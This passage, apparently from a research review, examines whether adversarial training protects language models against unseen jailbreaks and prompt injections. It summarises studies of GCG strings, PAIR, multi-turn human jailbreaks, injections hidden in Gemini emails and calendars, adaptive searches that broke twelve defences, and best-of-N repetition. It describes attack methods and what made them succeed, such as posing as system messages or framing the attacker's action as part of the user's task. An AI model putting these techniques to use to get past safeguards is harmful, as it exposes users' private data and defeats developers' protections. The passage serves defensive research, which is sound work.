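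Obidov and colleagues trained the defence on only 30 examples, 15 of them harmful requests paired with refusals and 15 of them harmless requests. In the main version, the harmful examples included five of each of three types: plain requests with no jailbreak, handwritten jailbreaks, and GCG, an attack that adds a computer-optimised string of odd characters to the request. They then repeated the training with one type at a time. The table gives averages for five open models tested on 2,115 harmful prompts of nine types. The last column covers harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to shoot a goal in football.

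| Harmful examples used in training | Harmful prompts rejected | Alarming but harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 71.2% | 8.6% |
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Optimised strings only | 97.2% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 10.1% |
| All three, with ordinary fine-tuning instead | 96.1% | 81.6% |

Training on plain requests alone, without any jailbreaks, gave almost the same protection as training on all three types together (96.44 percent compared with 96.58). Most likely, the original models already had a general ability to refuse, and the training made them use it more reliably. The training method fits this explanation because it taught refusals modelled on ones each original model already gave. This looks more like a boost to innate immunity than cross-protection.

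The test was easier than the phrase "nine types" suggests. One of the nine is the plain request, and five of the six that the main version had not trained on add optimised strings much like those of GCG. The sixth, PAIR, uses a second language model to write a persuasive prompt and revise it in response to the target's replies. Models trained only on plain requests rejected an average of 94 percent of PAIR prompts, compared with 49 percent for the original models, so the benefit did extend to a quite different attack.

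Those PAIR prompts were not in the training data, but they had not been adapted to the defended models either. When Obidov and colleagues let PAIR revise its prompts against those models, the share of attacks that got through roughly tripled, from 6 to 18 percent. The defence and the attack method were the same in both tests.

The last row of the table shows how cross-protection can be illusory. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same 30 examples, the models rejected about as many attacks, but four of the five gave a helpful response to fewer than 14 percent of harmless requests. A model that refuses everything also resists every unseen attack, so a high rejection rate on unseen families means little without the rate of helpful responses to harmless requests. Thirty examples are far fewer than a developer would use, so this row is a poor guide to what large-scale adversarial training can do.

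How well protection carries over also depends on how much the new attack family differs from those used in training. *Detecting Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a guard classifier that caught 99.98 percent of attacks from families left out of its training, with no false alarms. But all four families in the test were attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to it, so the guard may only have had to recognise that one goal.

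### Training on short attacks to stop long ones

Some attacks add an optimised string to the end of a request. Longer strings tend to make stronger attacks, but finding them for use in training takes more memory and time. A theorem in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on short strings can protect against much longer ones. To defend against strings of length M, developers can train on strings whose length is proportional to the square root of M. If attackers make their strings four times as long, the training strings need to be only twice as long.

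The proof concerns a much simpler system than a chatbot, a one-layer "linear transformer" that performs linear regression. Its prompt contains N worked examples, each pairing an input x with an output y that depends linearly on x. The model then has to predict y for a new x. The attacker adds M further examples to the prompt and shifts each x in them by up to a fixed distance, so as to make the prediction as wrong as possible. Adversarial training prepares the model for attacks with M_train such examples, and the attacker then uses M_test of them. Fu and colleagues prove that the model's expected squared error under attack obeys this bound:

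error ≤ O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² × M_test² / M_train⁴)

Here d is the number of dimensions in each x, and O(...) means "at most proportional to". Only the last term involves attack length. It depends on the fourth power of √M_test / M_train, so the bound stays the same as long as that ratio does.

The proof assumes that neither attack length grows faster than N, and that how far the attacker can shift each x grows with the square root of d. It also assumes that the weights start out small and with a particular structure, and that training continues indefinitely. The training minimises an upper limit on the error under attack, because the error itself was too hard to analyse.

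The theorem shows that longer attacks need not raise the upper bound on the error, but that bound may be high to begin with. For example, if M_train equals √M_test, the last term is proportional to N², which could be very large.

Experiments on real language models support the idea more strongly than the theorem alone does. Fu and colleagues trained five open models on GCG strings of 5 to 50 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and attacked them with strings of up to 120. On all five, the attack success rate rose with √M_test / M_train, where M_test is the length of the attack string and M_train the length of the training strings, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token strings cut attack success rates by at least 30 percent at every tested length. GCG uses the model under attack to search for its string, so this test was partly adaptive, but the models had been trained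 on strings found by the same method.

The protection described so far is within one attack family. The same study also tested two of the trained models, Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, against two attacks that use no optimised strings. Training on 20-token strings reduced the success rate of DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction, from 76 percent on Vicuna and 89 percent on Qwen to zero on both. It reduced PAIR's success rate from 84 to 42 percent on Vicuna and from 71 to 25 percent on Qwen. Longer training strings gave no further protection against PAIR, which succeeded 55 percent of the time on Vicuna and 26 percent on Qwen after training on 50-token strings.

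Training on meaningless strings therefore gave complete protection in this test against one unrelated attack and partial protection against another. Results varied even among the four string-based attacks that the models had not trained on. For two of them, the relationship with string length held on only some models. Fu and colleagues suggest that developers may need to train models on several attacks at once.

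### Do different attacks work in the same way?

Cross-protection would be easier to explain if different jailbreaks had the same effect inside the model. One way to test this is to compare activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared the activations for a harmful request on its own with those for the same request inside a jailbreak. They averaged the difference over many requests to get a "jailbreak vector" for each class of jailbreak. They then reran jailbreaks that had worked while subtracting a vector, usually one from a different class.

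On four models that are easy to jailbreak, subtracting an attack's vector cut the average success rate from 100 percent to between 0 and 14 percent, depending on the vector and the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same size cut it only to between 57 and 71 percent. Even the vector for GCG's meaningless strings blocked attacks written in ordinary language.

Ball and colleagues think that jailbreaks work largely by making a request register as less harmful. They found the direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless requests, and removed it from the jailbreak vectors, which block attacks when subtracted from a model's activations. On Vicuna-13B, the attack success rate after subtraction rose from 2 to 48 percent, so a little under half of the vectors' blocking effect had come from that direction. On MPT-7B, it rose only from 5 to 7 percent. The jailbreaks that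 lowered apparent harmfulness most were not the ones that succeeded most often. Lower apparent harmfulness seems to be an important shared mechanism on most of the models, but it can't be the only one.

Models that process images as well as text show something similar. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026), a defence based on a jailbreak direction from one dataset worked almost as well on others, with success rates within 1.7 percentage points of those with the original direction.

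Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. They made 10,800 jailbreak attempts with 35 attack methods and trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict which attempts would succeed. For methods included in the training, the probes were right more than 80 percent of the time on three of the five models and at least 70 percent on the others. When they left one method out and tested the probes on it, accuracy typically averaged below 70 percent and was often worse than guessing, except on a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning.

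Both findings can be true because the two teams made different comparisons. Ball's team compared requests with and without a jailbreak, which picks out what jailbreaks have in common. Kirch's team compared jailbreaks that worked with jailbreaks that failed, and a probe can't tell these apart using a feature that all jailbreaks share. Attacks might all push the model in the same direction but differ in what makes the push strong enough to succeed. The teams also studied different ranges of attacks, since Ball's team left out multi-turn attacks and requests encoded in base64 or a simple letter-substitution cipher.

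More detailed evidence about the components involved supports this middle position. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues) studied seven attacks on five models and identified, in each model, one attention head that promotes refusal and another that promotes compliance. It reports that all the attacks weaken the refusal head and strengthen the compliance head, but its figures contain exceptions.

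In Llama-2-7B, GCG and GPTFuzz acted on the same small set of components, but in different ways. GCG strengthened the compliance head almost to the level seen with harmless requests and left the refusal head at full strength. GPTFuzz, which evolves new prompts from handwritten templates, cut the refusal signal by 72 percent and hardly affected the compliance head.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* tested 33 attacks on 20 open models and found that persona-based jailbreaks worked on a second model far more often than cipher-based ones. One explanation is that natural-language attacks exploit something models have in common, while ciphers exploit the quirks of a particular model. If so, training on persona attacks would prepare a model poorly for ciphers.

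A shared mechanism helps to explain why *AttentionSwitch* could resist so many attacks after training on none, since strengthening the response to harmful requests should counteract anything that weakens it. It is weaker evidence that training on one attack family will protect against another. Ball's team blocked attacks by intervening directly in the activations, which shows that a defender can stop many attacks at the same point. A model that trains on one family may instead learn to recognise what those attacks look like, and the vector experiments don't rule this out. The intervention also lowered Qwen's score on a general knowledge exam by 16 percentage points, and Qwen was the model on which it blocked attacks most consistently.

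### Attacks spread over several turns

The best-known evidence against cross-protection is *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), in which experienced testers tried to break four defences built on the model Llama-3-8B. Most of these defences had done well against automated attacks that send a single message, but the testers could hold a conversation, as ordinary users do. In the automated column below, a harmful request counts as answered if any of six attacks worked. The figure for Cygnet is instead the result its developers had reported.

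| Defence | Approach | Automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | Alters the activations that lead to harmful answers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | Adversarial training on disturbed activations | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | Trains the model to refuse even partway through an answer | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | Closed-source system related to RR | 0% | 70.4% |

Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three testers could try the same request. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, and 92 percent of them needed more than one turn. Li and colleagues suggest that the defences may have failed because their developers had not considered attackers who use several turns. Refusal training often relies on short, single-turn exchanges.

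The study is only indirect evidence about adversarial training. Li and colleagues deliberately left out defences trained against a particular attack. Of the four defences they tested, only LAT is a form of adversarial training, and it trains the model on disturbances to its internal activations instead of written attacks. The comparison also leaves out the original Llama model, so it can't show how much protection the defences gave against human testers.

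The human attacks were adaptive as well as unseen, since the testers worked on the defended models and could change their approach after each reply. It is impossible to tell how much of their success came from having several turns and how much from human ingenuity. Adaptation alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because some of the automated attacks also adjust to their target. Li and colleagues advise against comparing the two columns directly. Even so, Cygnet's scores of 0 and 70.4 percent show that a perfect result on one set of attacks can reveal little about how a model will do on another.

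Automated attacks have since exploited the same weakness. *AutoAdv* (2025) describes a system that uses a model's earlier replies to plan its next message. The system succeeded 86 percent of the time over five turns and 35 percent in a single turn. In a later version of *AutoAdv*, success also rose with the number of turns on all four models tested, although the later turns added less.

Developers have responded by adding multi-turn attacks to the training data, which is ordinary vaccination against a known attack family. According to the review in *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), these defences improve robustness overall but can miss a risk that builds up gradually during a conversation. Other defences prevent harm by refusing so broadly that the model becomes less helpful.

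The multi-turn result in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* is more encouraging for cross-protection, because training on combinations of skills improved resistance even to attacks published later. But those attacks came from research papers, and the trained models did not face testers like Li's, who could spend half an hour looking for a combination that the training had missed.

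## What happens when attackers adapt to the trained model?

The human testers in the last section could change their approach after every reply, whereas a static test never changes. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind researchers tested an adversarially trained model, Gemini 2.5, against both fixed and adaptive attacks. The fixed set contained 1,799 prompts with injections that the researchers had tuned against the earlier Gemini 2.0. These injections succeeded 92 percent of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18 percent on Gemini 2.5. When the researchers tuned new injections against Gemini 2.5 itself, one method succeeded 94.6 percent of the time in a scenario involving the user's calendar. Another method, which had nearly always worked in that scenario on Gemini 2.0, never succeeded.

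### Inside the Gemini tests

In each test, the user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation in which an attacker has hidden instructions. These tell the model to pass on a private detail from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number. The attack succeeds only if the model calls the right function with the right number. The attacker can't see the conversation, so a single injection has to work in many different ones. Shi and colleagues therefore tuned each injection on one set of invented conversations and measured its success on another. They used three methods:

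- *Actor-Critic.* One language model proposes an injection, and another suggests improvements based on how close the target came to obeying.
- *TAP* (short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning). A language model develops several lines of attack at once and drops the least promising.
- *Beam search.* A program adds random word fragments to a plain malicious instruction and keeps those that make the target more likely to obey.

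The training data for Gemini 2.5 came from the same machinery:

1. The team invented a wide range of conversations, with different tools and different kinds of private information.
2. They ran the three attack methods, then had a language model rewrite the successful injections into thousands more for other situations.
3. For each successful attack, they produced a safe response by adding a warning not to reveal private information. A classifier then removed responses that still followed the injection, leaving those that completed the user's task.

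Google fine-tuned the model on these examples and added reinforcement learning. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar results show whether the protection extended to a new setting. Each attack in the table was tuned against the model it was tested on.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
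| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that the average success rate fell by about 47 percent. The figure is in percentage points, since the table shows a drop from 89 to 42 percent.

Despite the TAP row, the protection doesn't seem to have been limited to the tools in the training data, because the success rates of the other two attack methods fell more in the calendar scenario than in the email one. The 1,799 older prompts also used tools that the training had left out, so unfamiliar tools can't explain why the newly tuned attacks did so much better. Part of the gap may come from comparing different measures. The 18 percent is an average over a large set of prompts, while the 94.6 percent is the success rate of the best injection that TAP found, which is the one an attacker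 would use.

The comparison has two larger weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in much more than its adversarial training, and Shi and colleagues suspect that its greater ability made attacks written in ordinary language more effective. The comparison didn't include a version of Gemini 2.5 without that training, so it can't show how much the training achieved. The tests also used the same three attack methods as the training. Shi and colleagues say the model may have some protection against other methods, but they can't quantify it.

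Shi and colleagues also tested the warning as a defence in its own right, placing it after the retrieved text. In the calendar scenario, TAP succeeded 94.6 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 without the warning and 6.2 percent with it. Against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, TAP succeeded 10.8 percent of the time, so the warning provided most of the protection. This is a little surprising, because the safe responses in the training data came from a model that had received the same kind of warning. The training was partly an attempt to make the model behave as if the warning were always there, and against TAP it mostly failed. However, the warning could stop a user from sharing private details with someone they trust, and Shi and colleagues doubt that it would work as well against attacks with several steps.

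Tuning an attack against a defence does not always improve it. Shi and colleagues ran the three methods against eight other defences, including the warning, on Gemini 2.0. The tuned attacks did worse than the older ones in eight of the 24 combinations. They suspect that some defences give the search poor feedback while leaving the model just as vulnerable. A failed search, including the zero for beam search, is therefore weak evidence of safety.

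### Twelve defences

Other defences have done no better. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences and bypassed them all, each with a success rate above 50 percent. Later that year, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Its attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

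In all of the study's attacks, the attacker proposes candidates, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the scores to produce the next batch. In one version, reinforcement learning trains a language model to write better attacks. In another, a genetic algorithm keeps the best candidates and a language model suggests changes to them. The study also included a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand. On a subset of the scenarios, the genetic search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the people collectively succeeded every time.

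Three of the 12 defences work by training the model on existing attacks:

- *Meta-SecAlign* is the clearest case. Its developers took ordinary tasks, inserted an instruction from some other task using a stock template, and trained the model to prefer the response that ignored it. On the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo test environment, only 2 percent succeeded. The genetic search raised this to 96 percent.
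- *StruQ* trains a model to treat a marked section of its input as data and never as instructions. The attacker had to make the model print a set phrase instead of doing its task, and managed it in every case.
- *Circuit Breakers* is a defence against jailbreaks, and the attack succeeded on 100 percent of requests. This is the method called RR in the last section, and it is only loosely a form of adversarial training.

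Most of the successful attacks on these defences were written to look like messages from the system running the model. The training had apparently taught the models to ignore orders given in certain ways, rather than all orders in the data section.

The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues attacked each one with whichever method they thought most likely to break it. But as with Cygnet in the last section, Meta-SecAlign's near-perfect score on one set of attacks was little indication of how it would do on others.

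### The first attempt and the fifteenth

A success rate after hundreds of attempts could reflect persistence as much as adaptation. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, separates the two. It has 21 scenarios in which the attacker controls one piece of text that the defending model reads, such as a support ticket or a reply to a peer review. The attacker, also a language model, has up to 15 rounds to make the defender produce a forbidden output. It sees the defender's earlier replies, while the defender starts afresh each round.

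Jain and colleagues ran 945 of these contests with three models playing both roles. After one round, the attack success rate was 0 percent against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and 1 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. After 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9, 9.5 and 16.8 percent respectively, and still rising.

A later, smaller test on three scenarios compared attackers who could see their previous attempts and the replies with attackers who could not. Both groups had 15 attempts. The attackers with feedback won 13 of 36 contests, and those without it won none. Two of the 13 wins are debatable, because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but 11 wins to none would still be a large difference. In these scenarios, at least, learning from the replies mattered far more than the number of attempts.

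The defender can also learn within a conversation. When Jain and colleagues let it see the earlier rounds, the attacker's success rate fell from 57.4 to 31.5 percent. It fell further, to 14.8 percent, when they told the attacker to take the defender's memory into account. Wu and colleagues found that a record of unsafe work led agents to continue it, but a record of suspicious requests seems to make a model more cautious. This protection lasts only as long as the conversation, and the attacker can start a new one.

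Like Google, Jain and colleagues tried adding a warning, in this case an instruction to the defender to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. It cut the attack success rate from 40.7 to 25.9 percent across six scenarios, but the effect varied greatly between them. Attacks in which a forged authority tried to get a paper accepted went from 13 successes in 45 attempts to none. Attacks meant to extract a previous user's password succeeded 18 times in 45 with or without the warning, which did not mention passwords.

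### Putting the attacker inside the training loop

Nasr and colleagues allow one exception to their conclusion about adversarial training. In research on image recognition, training has produced real robustness when a search keeps finding new attacks against the model as it learns. Nasr and colleagues add that this robustness covers only the kinds of attack in the search. Meta-SecAlign's developers, by contrast, chose their attack templates before training began.

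Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, set out the mathematics for language models. In slightly simplified notation, the goal is to find the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of E [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a request from the training data and y is the response that the model should give. The attacker's change to the request is δ, and Δ is the set of changes that the attacker may make. L, the loss, measures how far the model is from giving the right response, and E means the average over the training data. The formula describes a contest with two alternating steps:

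1. The inner step, the maximum, holds the weights still and looks for the change that makes the model respond as badly as possible.
2. The outer step, the minimum, adjusts the weights so that the model responds better to the attack just found.

After each update to the model's weights, the search for the worst attack starts again, because the worst attack on the old weights may not be the worst on the new ones. Training on a fixed set of attacks skips this search. Each request comes with an attack, δ, that someone chose in advance, and the model only has to handle that one.

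The formula also shows where the protection ends. An attack outside Δ never enters the maximum, so training doesn't optimize against it. The same is true of requests unlike any in the training data, because the average doesn't include them. The search rarely finds the true maximum. If the worst attack it finds has a loss of 0.1, the true maximum is at least 0.1 and may be far higher. Training can therefore lower the measured loss while a stronger attack remains undiscovered.

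For images, Δ has a natural definition, such as all changes too small for a person to notice, and the search can adjust each pixel gradually in the most damaging direction. Text has no equally obvious definition, and a program can't change one word gradually into another, so it has to try many candidates. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) identifies this as the main computational burden of searching during training. *LocalAlign* (2026) estimates that one thorough version takes more than 10,000 times as much computation as normal training. Many researchers therefore search over small changes to the numbers that represent words inside the model, because those numbers can be adjusted gradually.

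Hu and colleagues show that a model's protection can depend closely on how attacks are searched for. They trained Llama-3-8B in three ways and tested it with several attacks. One repeatedly makes random changes to a request. Another, called inpainting, starts from a harmful answer and uses a second model to fill in prompts that would naturally lead to it.

| Training | Success of random alterations | Success of inpainting |
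|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% |
| Searched disturbances only | 0% | 88% |
| Inpainted prompts only | 88% | 23% |
| Both | 0% | 32% |

Each kind of training protected the model against one attack and left it open to the other. The other tested methods that included attacks in the training loop showed the same pattern, and inpainting defeated them between 75 and 94 percent of the time. Combining the two kinds of training gave the broadest protection, but for 36 percent of requests, at least one attack in the full test still worked. The model also answered fewer harmless but alarming-sounding questions, with its score falling from 66 to 46 percent.

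Training with a min-max objective doesn't guarantee that a defence will withstand adaptive attacks either. Data Sentinel, a prompt-injection detector trained this way, was one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Their attack redefined the user's task so subtly that the detector missed it in every case.

### The best result so far

The most encouraging evidence comes from *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which makes the search for strong injections practical by using commercial language models that can process many requests at once. For each of about 19,000 training examples, one model proposes eight injections, the target model responds, and another model scores the responses. The best injection goes into the next round. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the target model trains on the strongest injection found. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way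 took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors.

Chen and colleagues also fixed a flaw in Meta-SecAlign's training. To preserve the model's general abilities, that training keeps its behaviour close to the original model's on the same input. But the original model follows injected instructions, so this pulls the trained model back towards the behaviour the developers want to remove. *SecPO* instead keeps the model close to how the original would behave without the injection. The developers can easily work this out during training because they inserted the injection themselves and still have the clean input.

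The evaluation used three adaptive attacks that were not used in training, including the genetic search from *The Attacker Moves Second*. On Llama, their average success rate was 89.6 percent against Meta-SecAlign and 10.5 percent against the new model, with no loss of general ability. Both changes to the training reduced the genetic search's success rate, which fell from 89.1 percent against Meta-SecAlign to 29.2 percent after training on the searched attacks, and to 12.3 percent once the objective had changed as well.

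Chen and colleagues then trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on the injections they had already found against Llama. In AgentDojo, the genetic search broke Meta-SecAlign's version of this model in 63 of 80 cases and the new version in 7. This complicates the exception that Nasr and colleagues allow, because the training attacks were a fixed set that nobody had tuned to Qwen. Strong attacks and a better objective may matter more than searching against the model being trained.

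The protection also extended beyond what the formula guarantees. Although the training used only text, Qwen resisted every attack in a test that hid instructions in images, while attacks on Meta-SecAlign had succeeded at least 77 percent of the time. Hu's models did far worse against inpainting, probably in part because the two teams worked on different problems. Chen and colleagues assume that the system labels every input as trusted or untrusted, so the model only has to learn not to follow instructions in untrusted text. A jailbreak comes from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow, and no label marks the harmful ones.

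The attacks that still worked on Qwen mostly presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one benchmark, the model also completed the user's task in about half of the successful attacks, so the user might not notice anything wrong. Chen and colleagues expect future attacks to rely more on this kind of deception, and they don't consider prompt injection solved.

### Why vaccines outlast drugs

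Pathogens adapt to medicine too, but much more successfully to drugs than to vaccines. Six years after penicillin came into use, most samples of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in British hospitals were resistant to it. Most human vaccines have kept working for decades, and smallpox died out without producing a strain that could spread between vaccinated people. *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?* (Kennedy and Read, 2017) attributes the difference to two features of vaccines.

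Vaccines act earlier than drugs. A patient usually takes a drug after falling ill, when the body already contains an enormous number of pathogens and some may carry a mutation that helps them resist it. A vaccinated person's immune system responds while there are still few pathogens, which leaves little opportunity for mutations to arise or for a partly resistant strain to spread to someone else.

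Vaccines also act on many targets. A drug often blocks one step in one chemical process, so a single mutation may make it ineffective. A healthy person who has had a tetanus booster can have about 100 different antibodies to the toxin. A mutant would have to escape all of them at once, and then escape a different set in the next person.

The exceptions fit this explanation. The vaccines against Marek's disease, which affects chickens, prevented illness but let the virus multiply and spread, and the virus evolved to overcome two generations of them. Immunity from the hepatitis B vaccine depends almost entirely on one small target, and any of several single mutations can get around it. Influenza is a separate case, because it changes quickly even where nobody is vaccinated. In the model in *Vaccines Alone Cannot Slow the Evolution of SARS-CoV-2*, a COVID-19 vaccine can favour resistant strains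 even if it reduces transmission only modestly.

Adversarial training can meet the first condition in timing, since developers can train a model before anyone attacks it. But acting early helps a vaccine because it keeps the pathogen from multiplying, and adversarial training doesn't limit attacks this way because attackers write them outside the model. They can write as many after a refusal as before, and may learn something from the refusal. Limiting the number of requests or suspending an attacker's account would be closer to what a vaccine achieves by acting early.

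Whether training meets the second condition depends on the attacks it includes. Meta-SecAlign was trained on stock templates and resembles the hepatitis B vaccine, since attackers could get past it by changing how an attack was presented. Training on many strong and varied attacks comes closer to hitting many targets. Adding other defences could have the same effect, much as doctors combine HIV drugs so that the virus would need several mutations at once to escape. But Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of detectors. All copies of a model also share the same weaknesses, unlike people, whose antibodies differ, so an attack that works on one copy can be reused on the others.

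The deeper difference is that attackers can study a defence and plan for several obstacles at once. Pathogens can't, because mutations happen without regard to whether they help, so several useful ones rarely appear together. MELON, another of the 12 defences, runs the model a second time on a harmless task and flags an attack if the model takes the same actions both times. A search given no information about MELON succeeded 76 percent of the time. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search a full description of the defence, it found injections that behave differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95 percent.

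The Gemini results are similar. Beam search, which tries random additions and keeps those that help, is the closest of the three methods to mutation and selection. It nearly always failed against Gemini 2.5, while the two methods in which a language model writes the changes succeeded between 41 and 95 percent of the time. Random strings are also easier to recognise than ordinary sentences, which may explain some of the gap. But the contests that Jain and colleagues ran all used ordinary language, and again only the attackers who could learn from their failures won. Against such attackers, training on a fixed set of attacks works more like a single drug than a vaccine.

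### How hard do real attackers try?

These tests are arguably unfairly hard. Nasr and colleagues give the attacker a large amount of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can fail, not how much work that takes. Shi and colleagues attacked Gemini without the extra safeguards it has in Google's products and without any limit on requests. In both cases the defence stayed fixed while the attacker searched, whereas a developer can retrain the model between attacks. Few real attackers have all these advantages. Nasr and colleagues broke detectors but still recommend keeping them, because detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks.

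Medicine doesn't use such a harsh standard. Nobody would reject a measles vaccine because a laboratory might engineer a strain to evade it. Kennedy and Read (2020) called for earlier checks on resistance in *Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials*, and proposed studying samples that vaccine trials were already collecting from volunteers.

Gemini 2.5's 18 percent is probably a better guide than its 94.6 percent for someone who copies a published injection into a web page, gets one attempt at each victim and often never learns the result. The contests that Jain and colleagues ran suggest that recent models nearly always withstand a first attempt, at least from another language model.

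The objection is weaker when an attacker is willing to rehearse. An attacker can open an account with the same model, test injections until one works, and then send that one to a victim. Shi and colleagues did this in their attacks, tuning each injection on invented conversations before using it on new ones. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the same model, 67 percent of the replays worked. A skilled attacker can also publish an injection for others to copy, so most people who use it don't have to search for one themselves. Someone attempting a jailbreak doesn't need to rehearse, because the attacker is the user and sees every reply.

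## Is the protection complete, or does it only raise the number of attempts needed?

Even an attacker who learns nothing from a failure can try again. If the protection is leaky, meaning that each attempt still has some chance of success, a persistent attacker will probably get through eventually. Repeating a failed attack is pointless if the protection is all-or-nothing. The evidence on language models mostly suggests that their protection is leaky, though some requests are far better protected than others.

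### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened in the others. All of k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

In a public attack competition, 8.5 percent of attempts succeeded against one model and 0.5 percent against another. The table applies the formula to these rates. The last column shows how much lower the attacker's chances are against the better-protected model.

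| Attempts | p = 8.5% | p = 0.5% | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 0.5% | 94% |
| 28 | 92% | 13% | 86% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 39% | 61% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 92% | 8% |

An attacker needs 500 attempts to reach a 92 percent chance of success against the better model, about 18 times the 28 needed against the other. But after that many attempts, the better model's advantage in risk nearly disappears. Edlefsen made the same observation about leaky vaccines in people with many exposures.

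The value of the 0.5 percent model's protection therefore depends on whether the attacks are spread across many users or repeated by one attacker. If 1,000 users each face one attack, about 5 will be harmed, compared with 85 on the other model. By public health standards, that is an excellent result. If one attacker can make 500 attempts and needs only one success, both models will probably fail. A developer trying to keep weapons instructions from everyone faces the second situation, because one full answer may be all an attacker needs.

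Suppose instead that the protection is all-or-nothing, so that it always fails in 0.5 percent of cases and never fails in the rest. If 1,000 users are each attacked once, the expected number harmed is still 5, so testing each case once can't distinguish the two kinds of protection. But an attacker who tries the same case 500 times now has a 0.5 percent chance of success instead of 92 percent.

How much this helps depends on what a "case" is. If each case is a harmful request, someone who wants one particular answer will almost certainly never get it. If each case is a way of wording an attack, the attacker can try another, and the formula applies again with k as the number of wordings tried. The attacker also gains more from success, because a wording that works once will always work. It would harm all 1,000 users if sent to 1,000 users of the same model, whereas a leaky defence with a 0.5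 percent failure rate would still protect about 995.

Developers can also limit k, the number of attempts. If a developer suspends an account after 10 attempts, each account gives the attacker a 5 percent chance of success when p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.5 percent, and a 59 percent chance when p is 8.5 percent. The limit is much more useful when p is already low, though an attacker with 50 accounts can still make 500 attempts.

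### What happens when researchers keep trying

Real attempts vary in how likely they are to succeed. The best-known evidence comes from Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024). *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* describes a program that made random changes to the spelling and capital letters of a harmful request and sent the result to a model. It repeated this with new changes until it got a harmful answer or had made 10,000 attempts. The researchers used 159 requests and checked every apparent success by hand. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the way the success rate rose with more attempts is more informative than the rates themselves.

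Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6 percent of the requests when each was asked once, unaltered. It answered 41 percent within 100 altered attempts and 78 percent within 10,000. The same attack on GPT-4o, with 100 attempts at each request, succeeded on half of the requests and cost $9 in total.

A single value of p can't produce these figures. For attacks to succeed on 41 percent of requests within 100 attempts, p would have to be about 0.53 percent, and attacks would then succeed on more than 99 percent within 1,000. But they still failed on 22 percent of requests after 10,000 attempts.

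This is probably because some requests are harder to get answered than others. The easy ones are answered after few attempts, so the ones that remain are increasingly hard. Hughes and colleagues found that requests that took many attempts on one model usually took many on the others too, with rank correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 between most pairs of models.

If request i has its own probability p_i, the share of requests that give way within k attempts is

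1 − average of (1 − p_i)^k

When requests vary in difficulty, the chance of at least one success is never higher than the simple formula gives for the same average probability. If 0.5 percent is such an average, the 39 and 92 percent in the table are therefore upper limits, but only for attackers who don't learn from earlier attempts. The attackers who tuned their injections to Gemini 2.5 improved their chances as they went along, so the simple formula would have underestimated their overall chance of success.

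### Is there a law?

Hughes and colleagues found that their results roughly followed a power law:

−log(share of requests that give way) = a × k^(−b)

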